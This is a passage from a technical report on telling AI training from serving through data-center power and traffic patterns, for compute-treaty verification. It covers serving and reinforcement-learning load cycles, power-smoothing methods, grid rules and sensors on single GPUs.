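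SGLang's developers rebuilt the system on 96 H100 GPUs, with 32 for prefill and up to 72 for decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that during decode, each GPU handled 256 requests and each eight-GPU server produced 22,282 tokens per second. These figures imply that each request received a new token every 92 milliseconds, or at 11 Hz, close to the delay of about 100 milliseconds that the developers reported.

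The prefill groups iterated much more slowly. Each GPU took 16,384 prompt tokens per iteration, and a server read 50,302 tokens per second, so one iteration lasted 2.6 seconds. DeepSeek's own profiling data show 2.1 seconds for the same batch size. Most prefill pools should need less time per iteration, because this model is very large and each GPU read only 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per second.

| Job | GPUs in step | Time per cycle | Cadence |
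|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, DeepSeek's service | 144 | 48–86 ms | 12–21 Hz |
| Decode, open reproduction | 72 | 92 ms | 11 Hz |
| Prefill, DeepSeek's profile | 32 | 2.1 s | 0.48 Hz |
| Prefill, open reproduction | 32 | 2.6 s | 0.38 Hz |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | usually one second to tens of seconds | about 1 Hz or less |

Decode groups have iteration rates well above the training range, but a prefill group's rate falls in the middle of it. Prefill differs from training more clearly in size, since the job that trained V3 had 64 times as many GPUs running in step. Prefill iterations are probably also less regular in the live service than in these tests. DeepSeek's production servers processed about 32,200 new prompt tokens per second, roughly half the rate in its profile, so many batches were probably smaller or had to wait for requests.

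Serving on this scale also creates heavy traffic between servers. Using figures from Zhao and colleagues, one token at one expert layer causes about 189 kilobytes of traffic (nine copies of 7,000 numbers, at three bytes per number for the round trip). With 256 requests per GPU and 11 iterations per second, the total across all expert layers is about 30 gigabytes per second for each GPU, or 60 percent of what a 400-gigabit port can carry. The busiest port in SAKURAONE's 512-GPU training job averaged less than that over its peak minute, so heavy traffic between servers, like synchronized bursts, does not prove that a cluster is training a model.

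### How far the power falls

DeepSeek tried to remove the waiting that causes large power swings in training. Its serving system splits each batch in two, so the GPUs can compute on one half while exchanging data for the other. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a finer-grained version for the company's next models. The software processes experts in small waves, so the GPUs start computing on one wave while data for the next is still arriving. Computing, memory and network then all run at high load at once, and the report identifies a key constraint on speed as power throttling, in which a chip slows down to stay within its power limit.

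GPUs still spend some time waiting for the slowest one. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA measured this while GPUs read prompts of about 8,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1. The wait took up about 12 percent of the time when the amount of text per GPU varied by 20 percent. A waiting GPU may not drop to idle power, because SGLang's developers found that some exchange routines keep the chip busy while they wait for data. None of these works measured power at the timescale of an iteration, but the power dips should be much shallower than in synchronous training.

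### What the groups add up to at a site

DeepSeek's design appears to be common. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind also run prefill and decode separately and spread experts over many GPUs. A large site would hold many such groups of GPUs, each running independently.

An upper limit for their combined signal comes from assuming that each serving GPU swings as deeply as a training GPU, with an amplitude of 249 watts at the cadence. The square-root rule for independent groups then gives the following for a site with 100,000 GPUs:

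| GPUs per group | Number of groups | Combined amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3,125 | 0.45 MW |
| 144 | about 694 | 0.94 MW |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 MW |
| 4,000 | 25 | 5.0 MW |
| 100,000 (one training run) | 1 | 24.9 MW |

Groups of DeepSeek's size would thus produce less than a twentieth of the signal of one training run, even with dips this deep. Averaging reduces the signal less at a smaller site. DeepSeek's daily totals and throughput per server imply that, on average, about 131 servers were decoding and 95 were processing prompts, or roughly seven decode groups and 24 prefill groups. If they were all in one building, the same assumption gives a signal of about 0.1 megawatts for decode and 0.04 for prefill. The 2,048 GPUs that trained V3 would give 0.5 megawatts, only about five times the decode signal.

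If groups grew to 4,000 GPUs, decode could add up to 5 megawatts near 11 Hz, but a meter that averages over half a second would register at most 6 percent of that, or 0.3 megawatts. Prefill groups of that size would be more troublesome because averaging barely reduces a cadence of 0.4 Hz. If the GPUs fell to idle for 50 milliseconds between iterations of 2.6 seconds, each GPU's power would vary with an amplitude of only about 26 watts at that frequency. The site's total would be 0.05 megawatts with groups of 32 and 0.5 megawatts with groups of 4,000, the same as the line from a synchronous training run on about 2,000 GPUs.

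Groups of thousands seem unlikely in the near future. Zhao and colleagues put the fastest arrangement at one expert per GPU, which V3 would reach at 288 GPUs, counting the 32 spare copies. SGLang's developers also found that the work became harder to balance as groups grew, so more GPUs waited for the busiest one. More recent deployments have stayed within DeepSeek's range or below it:

- LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) used 128 H200 GPUs in total for Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model.
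- LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) tested decode groups of 32 and 16 workers for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3.

Engineers are also trying to end the lockstep. In the system by Li, Peng and colleagues, a GPU copies the experts it needs from its neighbors' memory instead of sending its tokens away and waiting for them, so each GPU can run at its own pace. Total output per GPU rose by 8.8 percent at speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second for each user. The method suits prefill best, because reading a long prompt takes long enough for the copying to happen in the background. If operators adopt it for prefill, the slow prefill cadence that overlaps with training would disappear.

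### Serving by day, training by night

DeepSeek published figures for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. They cover its website, app and programming interface:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Servers in use at the peak | 278 (2,224 GPUs) |
| Servers in use on average | 226.75 (1,814 GPUs) |
| Prompt tokens | 608 billion, including 342 billion reused from earlier requests |
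| Answer tokens | 168 billion |

DeepSeek used all its nodes for serving at the daytime peak, then moved some to research and training at night. The peak number of nodes in use was 1.23 times the average. The equivalent ratio for tokens in Azure's conversation service was higher, at 1.7, but the two ratios measure different things because a node can stay in use while its load falls. DeepSeek also offered a discount at night, which may have moved some demand out of the day.

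If all 278 servers were available around the clock, an average of 51 were free for other work, or about 9,800 GPU-hours per day. If those hours were concentrated into ten hours of the night, about 1,000 GPUs would be free during that time. At the same 249 watts per GPU, one synchronous job of that size would have a spectral line of about 0.25 megawatts. DeepSeek did not disclose what ran on the free servers. If they ran a set of small experiments instead, there would be several weaker lines at different frequencies.

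The site's average power might hardly change at the switch between serving and training, because a training GPU draws about as much power as a busy serving GPU. A meter that takes one reading every 15 minutes could therefore record nearly constant power all day. A faster meter could show a spectral line at 1 Hz or below that appears in the evening and disappears in the morning. In a spectrum averaged over the whole day, a line present for ten hours would keep only 42 percent of its power, so a verifier would do better to compute a separate spectrum for each hour.

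Assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second, the 9,800 GPU-hours in one such night yield about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. Under the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, one night of training would exceed the threshold for approval and monitoring, and about 70 nights would reach the threshold for a ban.

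## Reinforcement learning runs

After pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text, developers improve it further with reinforcement learning. The model answers practice problems, a program or another model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is serving work, so one training run contains both kinds of load. Each cycle has four stages:

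1. The generators, which are GPUs running the current model in a serving engine, write several answers to each problem, often 8 to 16.
2. A scoring program checks the answers, for example by running code against tests. Much of this work happens on ordinary processors.
3. The trainer, a group of GPUs working in lockstep, compares the scores of answers to the same problem, computes gradients and updates the model.
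4. The trainer sends the new parameters, or weights, to the generators.

Generation usually takes longest because decode is sequential, while the trainer can process a whole answer in parallel.

### Synchronous designs

In a synchronous design, every answer in the batch must be complete before the update starts, and the next round must wait for the new weights. The same GPUs often alternate between generating answers and updating the model. Qin, He and colleagues (2025) timed this cycle in *Seer* on workloads from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. With the company's Kimi K2 model on 256 GPUs, generation took 87 percent of the cycle, the update 10 percent and the weight transfer 3 percent. With a 72-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, the split was 63, 31 and 6 percent.

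The paper doesn't give the cycle's length, but its idle-time figures allow an estimate. In one generation phase of the 72-billion-parameter model, each group of eight GPUs ran out of work early and sat idle for 1,580 seconds on average, or 37 percent of the phase, so the phase lasted about 71 minutes. If generation took 63 percent of that cycle, the whole cycle lasted about 113 minutes.

The groups ran out of work at very different times because some answers were much longer than others. The first group finished 70 percent of a phase ahead of the last. If the groups finished at an even rate over that stretch, they would wait 35 percent of the phase on average, close to the measured 37 percent. This gives a simple load curve for the 128 GPUs. It assumes 600 watts for a generating GPU and 640 for a training one, in line with H100 measurements by Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The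 Hidden Cost of Thinking*, and 100 watts for a waiting one:

| Stage | Duration | GPU power |
|---|---|---|
| All groups generate | 21 min | 77 kW |
| Groups finish one after another | 50 min | falls from 77 to about 17 kW |
| Update | 35 min | 82 kW |
| Weight transfer | 7 min | about 13 kW |

This swing is slow enough that a utility meter that takes a reading every 15 minutes would record seven points per cycle. Pretraining looks almost flat on the same meter. Other runs have shorter cycles. *SortedRL* (2026) puts one generation phase of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at 15 to 20 minutes, so tracking it would need a reading every few minutes.

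The length of the cycle varies. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average answer from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 64 GPUs grew from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, which would have made the generation phase much longer. Better scheduling shortens this phase. Qin and colleagues' system raised generation speed by 44 to 104 percent and shortened the tail, in which only the last few answers are still running, by 72 to 94 percent. A verifier should therefore expect a repeated rise and fall without a fixed frequency.

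The share of time spent on generation also varies. He and colleagues measured 84 percent for a coding run, 91 percent for a math run, and more than 95 percent when answers could reach 32,000 tokens. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found only 49 to 58 percent for a model trained with prompt and answer lengths from Azure traffic.

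### Asynchronous designs

An asynchronous design puts generators and trainers on separate chips, and the generators keep writing while the trainer works on finished answers, some of which come from a slightly older version of the model. Qin and colleagues argue that these outdated answers can harm the final model, so many developers still prefer synchronous runs, though others have switched. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes asynchronous training in every reinforcement learning stage of an NVIDIA model, on up to about 1,000 GPUs. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a configured capacity of up to 1,920 trainer GPUs and 8,576 generator GPUs, so generators made up 82 percent of the total.

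One of the best-documented runs is that of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version used 20 servers for generation and eight for training, with eight H100 GPUs in each. A typical cycle took 1,000 seconds, of which the trainer worked for 125. At the same power levels as before, the load curve is:

| | While the trainer works (125 s) | While it waits (875 s) |
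|---|---|---|
| 160 generator GPUs | 96 kW | 96 kW |
| 64 trainer GPUs | 41 kW | 6 kW |
| Total | 137 kW | 102 kW |

The curve stays high, with a short bump every 17 minutes that is much shallower than the synchronous swing. Morrison and colleagues' energy totals for this model imply an average of about 600 watts per generator GPU and 212 watts per trainer GPU. In the example, trainer GPUs average only 168 watts, so the real bumps were probably longer, or the waiting GPUs drew more than 100 watts. The developers also say that the trainer waited 75 percent of the time, which would make each bump 250 seconds long.

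*FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) reports timings for each cycle of a smaller run in which the cloud company Snowflake trained a model to fix software. The run used 24 NVIDIA B200 GPUs for generation and eight for training. A cycle averaged 22.4 minutes, with the trainer busy for 1,013 seconds and waiting for 331. Over eleven cycles, the length ranged from 1,137 to 1,690 seconds and typically varied by about 14 percent. The cycle's spectral line would lie near 0.0007 Hz, and by the width formula of Kimpson and colleagues it would be about an eighth as wide as its frequency. An observer would need many hours of data to find it.

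The trainer updated the model only once per cycle, but it also had a faster rhythm because it split each batch into about 140 micro-batches, judging by the token counts. Each took about seven seconds, which gives a frequency of 0.14 Hz, well within the usual range for training steps. Yao and He did not record power, so it is unclear how far the GPUs' power draw falls between micro-batches.

### Which signs of training remain

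Both designs still have the lockstep rhythm, but it is weaker. In a synchronous run, it occurs on all the GPUs, but only during the update, which takes 31 percent of the cycle for the 72-billion-parameter model and 10 percent for Kimi K2. In an asynchronous run, it occurs only on the trainer.

At the 249 watts per GPU of the earlier example, pretraining on 224 H100 GPUs would produce a line with an amplitude of about 56 kilowatts. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning run also used 224 GPUs, but only 64 trained, so its line would reach 16 kilowatts for an eighth of the time. In a spectrum averaged over several hours, the line's strength, measured as amplitude squared, would be about 1 percent of the pretraining value. As with DeepSeek's night shift, separate spectra would show the line better. Windows of about a minute would be short enough for at least one to fall entirely within each update.

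The same calculation for Beam's model gives 1.5 megawatts for pretraining on 6,144 GPUs. The reinforcement learning stage had a larger capacity of 10,496 GPUs, but its line would be at most 0.5 megawatts, and less if the trainer GPUs were split among several jobs.

Reinforcement learning runs also have no daily cycle, because the generators work through a list of problems and don't depend on users being awake. In Yao and He's run, each engine had room for 112 tasks and was writing text for about 77 of them at any time, while the rest waited for commands to finish. A large batch job for a paying customer would be just as steady.

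### Weight transfers

Each cycle ends with a weight transfer, which ordinary serving doesn't need. In Yao and He's run, the trainer sent about 260 gigabytes of weights to six engines, and generation paused for the transfer, which averaged 18.6 seconds. The network could have delivered the data to each server in 0.7 seconds. Most of the remaining time went to collecting, converting and loading the weights.

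If 8,000 generator GPUs in one run paused together and fell from 600 to 100 watts each, the site's power would drop by 4 megawatts. This drop would recur every cycle and is about eight times the amplitude of the trainer's line in the Beam example.

How visible the pause is depends on the software. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes systems in which the generators and the trainer stop until the slowest engine has its new weights. In *Motif 3* (2026), the generators pause together briefly and then continue their unfinished answers. The Olmo 3 generators take new weights without pausing, each on its own schedule. *Laminar* (2025) describes generators that fetch new weights at different times.

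Weight transfers are also getting faster and smaller. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports transfers of 1.3 seconds for models of up to a trillion parameters, compared with tens to hundreds of seconds using existing software. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reduces the data sent by a factor of about 60 to 100. Engineers make these changes to keep expensive chips busy, but the changes also remove a sign of training that a verifier could use.

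Generators can also be in a different building. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run with generators spread over many locations, which used weights at least two steps old because the transfer took so long. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would bring a terabyte into each remote site per cycle. Over a 1,000-second cycle, that averages 8 gigabits per second, more than the text traffic of the whole GitHub Copilot sample. A 60- to 100-fold reduction in the data sent would lower the average to about 0.1 gigabits per second, which is easy to miss among other traffic.

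### Published measurements

No facility meter readings from a reinforcement learning run appear to be public. The closest measurements come from GPU sensors. Morrison and colleagues recorded power more than once a second but published only averages for each stage. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang (2026) read sensors five times a second during NVIDIA runs on 16 to 80 GPUs. Their totals leave out CPUs, network equipment and cooling.

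Their results suggest that a waiting GPU doesn't always fall to idle power. In a synchronous run with eight generator and 32 trainer GPUs, lowering the clock speed of whichever group was waiting apparently saved 11 to 13 percent of the energy while the working GPUs stayed at full speed, so the waiting GPUs had been drawing a good deal of unnecessary power by default. Power dips in such runs would be shallower than in the load curves above, and software that saves this energy would deepen them.

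Traffic data are just as limited. *OrchestrRL* (2026) maps traffic among 72 processes, 40 for generation and 32 for training, normally running one per GPU. The trainers exchange data in regular patterns across their whole group. The generators communicate almost entirely within small separate groups, as independent serving replicas do. Traffic between the two sides comes in bursts when the weights change. An observer inside the building could probably identify the trainer from such a map, but would need the bursts to link it to the generators.

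### Generation under a rule that permits serving

A rule that treats all generation as permitted serving would exempt most of the chips in these runs: 71 percent for Olmo 3, 75 percent for Yao and He's run and up to 82 percent for Beam's. Generation used 88 percent of the electricity in Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning run. If the chips that do the generation were in a separate building, the rule would treat that whole building as a serving site.

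The exemption matters less if the rule counts arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two because it needs only the forward pass. Olmo 3's trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10^21 operations. Generating those tokens took about 1.2 × 10^21, plus some for answers that the trainer discarded. Generation was therefore about a quarter of the arithmetic, although it used most of the chips.

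A verifier who can't see how many operations the run performed would have to estimate the number from chip-hours. At 400 trillion operations per second, the run's 95,900 GPU-hours would come to 1.4 × 10^23 operations, nearly 30 times the real figure. The estimate is above the draft treaty's 10^22 threshold for approval and monitoring, while the real figure is below it, so the rule would need to specify which measure counts.

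Inspecting the serving software wouldn't show whether chips are serving customers or running generation for reinforcement learning. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single software library that handles both, and Morrison and colleagues call the generator's work "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment." A better test is how often the weights change. A customer service can keep one version of a model for weeks, while generators in these runs receive a new one every 17 to 22 minutes. Checking this would require access to the chips or their software.

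Even that test would miss text that a model writes before training begins. The Olmo 3 developers spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer, mostly generating training data. By their power estimates, this used about 2.0 gigawatt-hours of electricity, slightly more than all the final training runs for the Olmo 3 models combined. The work needed no trainer or weight transfers while it ran. A rule that covered it would have to depend on how a model's output is used, which neither power nor traffic timing can reveal.

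## Power smoothing between the chips and the grid

Any smoothing between the chips and the facility meter weakens the 24.9-megawatt line from 100,000 synchronized GPUs. Operators have several reasons to smooth power that are unrelated to hiding a training run, so a verifier can't treat a smooth power curve as a sign of bad faith.

### Why operators flatten the swings

A power grid has natural frequencies at which small repeated pushes can build into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges. Below about 1 Hz, distant parts of the grid can swing against each other across long transmission lines. Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, generators in the same plant or neighboring plants can swing against each other. From 7 Hz to more than 100 Hz, the heavy sections of a single turbine twist against one another along their shared shaft, which can fatigue the metal until the shaft fails.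 A job with a two-second step varies its power draw at 0.5 Hz, which is in the first range, and has harmonics in the second. The 5 to 30 Hz fluctuations in some training loads overlap with the third.

Generators also need time to follow a change in load. According to Jensen and colleagues, even fast gas turbines change their output by only 10 to 20 megawatts per minute, while the example job drops by 66.7 megawatts almost at once. Utilities have turned down some data center projects because of the instability training could cause. An operator that smooths its load may therefore get a grid connection it would otherwise be refused.

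### How a utility writes its limits

A utility can limit a load's behavior over time, its frequency content, or both. The time limits usually consist of maximum rates of increase and decrease, called ramp limits, and a dynamic range, which is how far power may move over short intervals before the ramp limits apply. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports ramp limits of 10 megawatts per minute in Alberta and up to 60 in Denmark. At Alberta's rate, a drop of 66.7 megawatts would have to take nearly seven minutes. Without a dynamic range, the load could change by only a sixth of a megawatt in one second, so the power swings within a training step would have to be almost entirely smoothed out.

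The frequency limits cap the load's variation within a critical band. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, the band from 0.1 to 20 Hz may hold at most 20 percent of the load's total harmonic energy. An unsmoothed job with a two-second step would exceed this limit, because its spectral lines start at 0.5 Hz and nearly all their energy lies inside the band.

A cap in megawatts gets harder to meet as a job grows. If Southern Company's 10-megawatt cap applies to the amplitude of a line, the example job could use at most about 40,000 H100s without smoothing.

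### Filler computation

The quickest remedy is to run extra work on the GPUs while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built a system called Firefly that monitors each GPU's activity, runs matrix multiplications when it drops, and discards the results. Firefly could raise a GPU's power to its full rating and slowed training by less than 5 percent.

The filler could in principle be useful work, but saving and restoring a second job's state would take too long, because the filler has to start within 50 milliseconds to counter a 20 Hz swing. The GPU's most reliable power counters update only every 100 milliseconds, so Firefly reads faster counters every millisecond, which occupies many processor cores. A fault in the filler can also crash the training job. A cloud provider needs its customer's cooperation to run the filler, because the customer usually controls the GPUs directly.

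The largest cost is electricity. In the square-wave example, a GPU draws 700 watts for 80 percent of the step and 100 watts for the rest, an average of 580 watts. Filling every gap to 700 watts raises the average by 21 percent.

Any delay before the filler starts leaves a short dip in each step. With a 20-millisecond delay, 100,000 GPUs would produce a spectral line of about 1.3 megawatts at the cadence. Its harmonics would be almost as strong up to 10 Hz, so much of the remaining variation would be at higher frequencies than before. A slowdown of up to 5 percent would also lower a 0.5 Hz cadence by up to 0.024 Hz.

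### A power floor on the GPU

NVIDIA's GB200 has a similar function in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power, limits on how fast power may rise and fall, and a stop delay, which is how long the GPU holds the minimum after its work ends. The chip's own power controller applies these settings, so the response is fast and the training software doesn't need to change.

Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65 percent of rated power on a real GB200 with an artificial square-wave load. They then simulated a floor of 90 percent, the highest setting, on their published training trace, where it increased energy use by 10.5 percent. The increase depends on how long the GPUs wait. With a 90 percent floor, the square-wave job would use 18 percent more energy because its GPUs spend a fifth of each step at idle power.

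The floor shrinks the power swing without changing its frequency. A 90 percent floor, which keeps GPUs between 630 and 700 watts instead of 100 and 700, reduces the line from 24.9 to 2.9 megawatts. A 65 percent floor would leave 10.2 megawatts.

The power-smoothing hardware has a limited lifetime that depends on how often the function runs and how much extra energy it uses, and the GB200 includes a counter to track this. Operators also have little reason to set a high power floor on serving GPUs, because a GPU that draws 400 watts while decoding would waste another 230 watts to reach it.

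### A 100-megawatt job with a 10-megawatt limit

Choukse and colleagues illustrate the limits of the GPU power floor with a 100-megawatt training job that a utility allows to vary by 10 megawatts. The floor can't go above 90 percent of rated power, and the GPU's short peaks can't be capped below 110 percent. Power can therefore still vary by 20 percent, or 20 megawatts, which is twice what the utility allows.

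This calculation counts the whole load as GPU power and assumes that the peaks reach the utility. If GPUs drew only 60 of the 100 megawatts, the range would be 12 megawatts, which is still over the limit. If the rack's power supplies absorbed the peaks, as they normally do, the range would be 10 megawatts across the full load, which meets the limit with no margin. A floor alone is therefore a poor way to meet a tight specification, though it may be enough for a looser one.

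Storage can meet the same limit with little energy. Suppose a two-second training step draws 100 megawatts during 1.6 seconds of computing and 14 megawatts during a 0.4-second pause. If batteries charge during the pause and discharge during the computing, the grid can supply 75 megawatts in the pause and 85 during the computing. The batteries have to absorb about 61 megawatts for 0.4 seconds, or about 6.7 kilowatt-hours, so they need high power but little capacity. They also cut the site's peak demand by 15 megawatts.

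### Storage in the rack

Choukse and colleagues favor storage in each rack because the equipment that converts alternating to direct current is already there and a failure affects only that rack. NVIDIA's GB300 racks already have capacitors in their power supplies, but according to Jensen and colleagues these cover changes of up to about 60 milliseconds. A 0.4-second pause lasts longer than that, so power caps and filler work have to handle the rest.

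EasyRider, the system that Jensen and colleagues built at Stanford, combines a passive filter for fast changes with a battery for slower ones. The battery makes the power drawn from the grid follow the rack's power gradually:

dP_grid/dt = β(P_rack − P_grid)

Here β is the ramp limit as a fraction of rated power per second. The prototype used β = 0.1, so after a sudden change the grid's share closes 63 percent of the gap in 10 seconds and 95 percent in 30. For a regular swing of frequency f, the fraction that gets through is 1/√(1 + (2πf/β)²):

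| Cadence | Share of the swing that reaches the grid |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 1.6% |
| 0.5 Hz | 3.2% |
| 0.1 Hz | 16% |
| 0.045 Hz (a dip every 22 seconds) | 33% |

The passive filter removes still more above about 4 Hz. Smoothing reduces slow power swings least, so a job whose power falls every 22 seconds would keep a third of its spectral line, while a job with a one-second step would lose nearly all of it.

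In tests, the prototype kept a replayed training trace within its ramp limit of 10 percent per second and kept frequency content above 2 Hz under a strict cap. The prototype handled only 10 kilowatts, while modern AI racks draw more than 100. In a comparison on an old server with two GPUs, the prototype used 19 percent less energy than filler computation, partly because the filler needed a warm-up period.

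The parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt, which the researchers estimate is less than 1.25 percent of the price of a GB200 rack. At that rate, storage for a 100-megawatt job would cost $35 million. A 90 percent GPU floor with the simulated 10.5 percent overhead would waste about $7.6 million of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the storage would pay for itself in under five years. Wear should not be much of an obstacle, because the battery uses less than 1 percent of its capacity for smoothing, and a model of battery aging predicts a life of about 60 years on an H100 trace and about ten on a harsher one.

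Some designs put the storage where the site meets the grid. You, Lou and Yang (2026), in *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, simulated a battery to handle slow changes in power and a supercapacitor to handle quick ones. A supercapacitor charges and discharges faster than a battery but holds less energy. In a model of the northeastern US grid, the two together cut the frequency deviations of every monitored generator by more than 80 percent. The wiring inside the building would still carry the full swing, which matters when a verifier chooses where to put a meter.

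### What remains on the facility meter

For the example job of 100,000 H100s with a two-second step, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Line at 0.5 Hz | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 MW | none |
| GPU floor at 65% | 10.2 MW | 12% |
| GPU floor at 90% | 2.9 MW | 18% |
| Filler to full power, 20 ms delay | 1.3 MW | 21% |
| Rack battery, β = 0.1 | 0.8 MW | battery and conversion losses |

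The rack battery leaves a line as strong as that of about 3,200 unsmoothed GPUs, or about as strong as the combined swing of the 1,000 independent serving replicas in the earlier example. The line is much narrower in frequency than the replicas' swing.

Storage also reduces the power swings of serving racks that have it. If every rack in a building has the same storage equipment, training and serving variation at a given frequency shrink by the same factor, so the training line stands out from serving as clearly as before. Variation from cooling equipment and meter errors does not shrink, so these become the main obstacles to detecting the line.

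Choukse and colleagues recommend combining GPU-level smoothing with rack storage. A 90 percent floor followed by the same battery would leave a line of about 0.1 megawatts. They also recommend that operators continuously monitor the site's power spectrum and throttle the load if a dangerous frequency appears. An operator with such a system would have much the same data a verifier needs.

### Starts, stops and checkpoints

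A battery sized for training steps is too small to smooth the drop in load when a job ends. Suppose the 100-megawatt job stops in Alberta and its load falls to 14 megawatts. If the site's draw from the grid falls by 10 megawatts per minute, it takes 8.6 minutes to match the new load. The site has to absorb about 6.1 megawatt-hours in that time, roughly 900 times the 6.7 kilowatt-hours that the batteries handle in each step. Because such events are rare, Choukse and colleagues doubt that building enough storage for them is worthwhile.

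Burning the energy makes more sense when a job ends. The GPUs can hold their minimum power and then reduce it at the permitted rate. The 6.1 megawatt-hours would cost about $600 per stop, whereas burning power in every training step costs millions of dollars a year. The best mix therefore uses storage for the training steps and the GPUs for the ramps.

In either case, the site's power still ends at the lower level. A meter that records one-minute averages would show a decline over several minutes instead of a sudden drop, and an equally gradual rise when a job starts.

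With the prototype's settings, the power drop from a five-second checkpoint pause would reach the grid at 39 percent of its full depth, and the drop from a 30-second pause at 95 percent. A GPU power floor would cover the longer pause only if the floor's stop delay were at least 30 seconds, and every GPU would burn power throughout the pause.

### Deployment and rules in 2026

No operator or grid body appears to have published how many sites smooth their training load. NVIDIA's recent hardware includes the GPU functions, but operators may not switch them on. The load at the data center in the Dominion case was still visibly cycling in July 2025.

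Grid rules only partly encourage data centers to smooth their power draw. They have focused on the risk that many data centers will disconnect at once when the voltage dips. In July 2024, a transmission fault caused 1.5 gigawatts of data centers in Northern Virginia to disconnect together, and ERCOT has found that losing 2.0 to 2.6 gigawatts of load could destabilize the Texas grid.

Texas responded with a rule on ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a disturbance. The state's utility commission approved it on July 9, effective August 1, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Its two new sections cover voltage and frequency ride-through for large computing loads. The rule also governs how loads return to normal so that power doesn't rise too quickly, according to *Large Load Risk* from Texas RE, the state's reliability monitor. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026)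 explains that some older sites are exempt but may have to reduce their power use at times. A site that fails to ride through an event faces no immediate penalty. The site has 90 days to investigate after ERCOT asks and another 90 to write a plan for fixing the problem, Utility Dive reports.

NERC's national standards are further from taking effect:

- In March, a summary by the New York State Reliability Council, NYSRC (2026), noted that existing standards set no specific limit on how fast large loads may ramp.
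- On July 16, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file standards for computing loads by the end of the year, as NERC (2026) told a Texas working group.
- In August and September, NERC took comments on three new standards. The notice from NERC (2026) lists their subjects as connection studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring.
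- In October, the standards passed their final ballot. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would apply to computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above.
- In November, NERC and PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, sent separate proposals to FERC, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

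Guidance on the swings themselves is voluntary. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) advises utilities to include ramp limits in megawatts per minute in their connection requirements, and large loads to reduce their variability with software or hardware. It also notes that most balancing standards judge performance over 30 minutes or more, so they can miss problems that develop within a minute. You et al. add that NERC has suggested limits on oscillation, including frequency-dependent caps on amplitude. As of June, California's grid operator, CAISO, was still evaluating limits on slow and fast cycling, according to its *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026). For now, how much a data center operator must smooth depends mainly on its local utility, so two identical training runs could have very different power draw at the meter.

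The most useful development for a verifier may be NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which in May urged utilities to collect each computing site's expected ramp rates and its uses, listing AI training and inference separately and giving percentages for mixed sites. It also recommended a new review when a site changes to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, and recorders that run continuously at low resolution and switch to high resolution during disturbances. Utilities had to reply by August 3 but face no penalty if they don't follow the recommendations. If they do follow them, a party other than the site's operator will hold both a declaration of what the site is for and a record of its power.

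## Sensors on single GPUs

A battery in the rack smooths the power drawn from the grid, but not the current from the power supply to the GPU. A sensor on the GPU's cable can also detect much faster changes than a facility meter. In 2026, three studies used sensors on or next to single GPUs to tell training from other work, and all three did well. However, much of what they relied on is lost when one meter measures thousands of chips together.

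### A probe on the power cable

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. The probe is a coil that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. They sampled its output 10 million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 came from 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training. The rest came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

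A program computed 30 features from each recording, such as how the signal's power was spread over frequencies, how often the signal repeated and how much of the time it was quiet. None depended on the absolute size of the current. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then classified the work as AI or not and, if it was AI, as training or not. On models it had not been trained on, it was right 97 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always choosing the most common class.

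The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, the part of the step in which the GPU changes the model's parameters. The forward and backward passes keep the arithmetic units busy, but the update does little arithmetic on a lot of data, so memory speed probably limits it and the current becomes quieter. Inference has no such phase. Gargiulo and Kulp's separate test for this dip compares the quietest 20 milliseconds of a recording with its typical level. To avoid mistaking an idle moment for an update, the test also requires more than half of the dip's spectral power to lie below 10 kHz.

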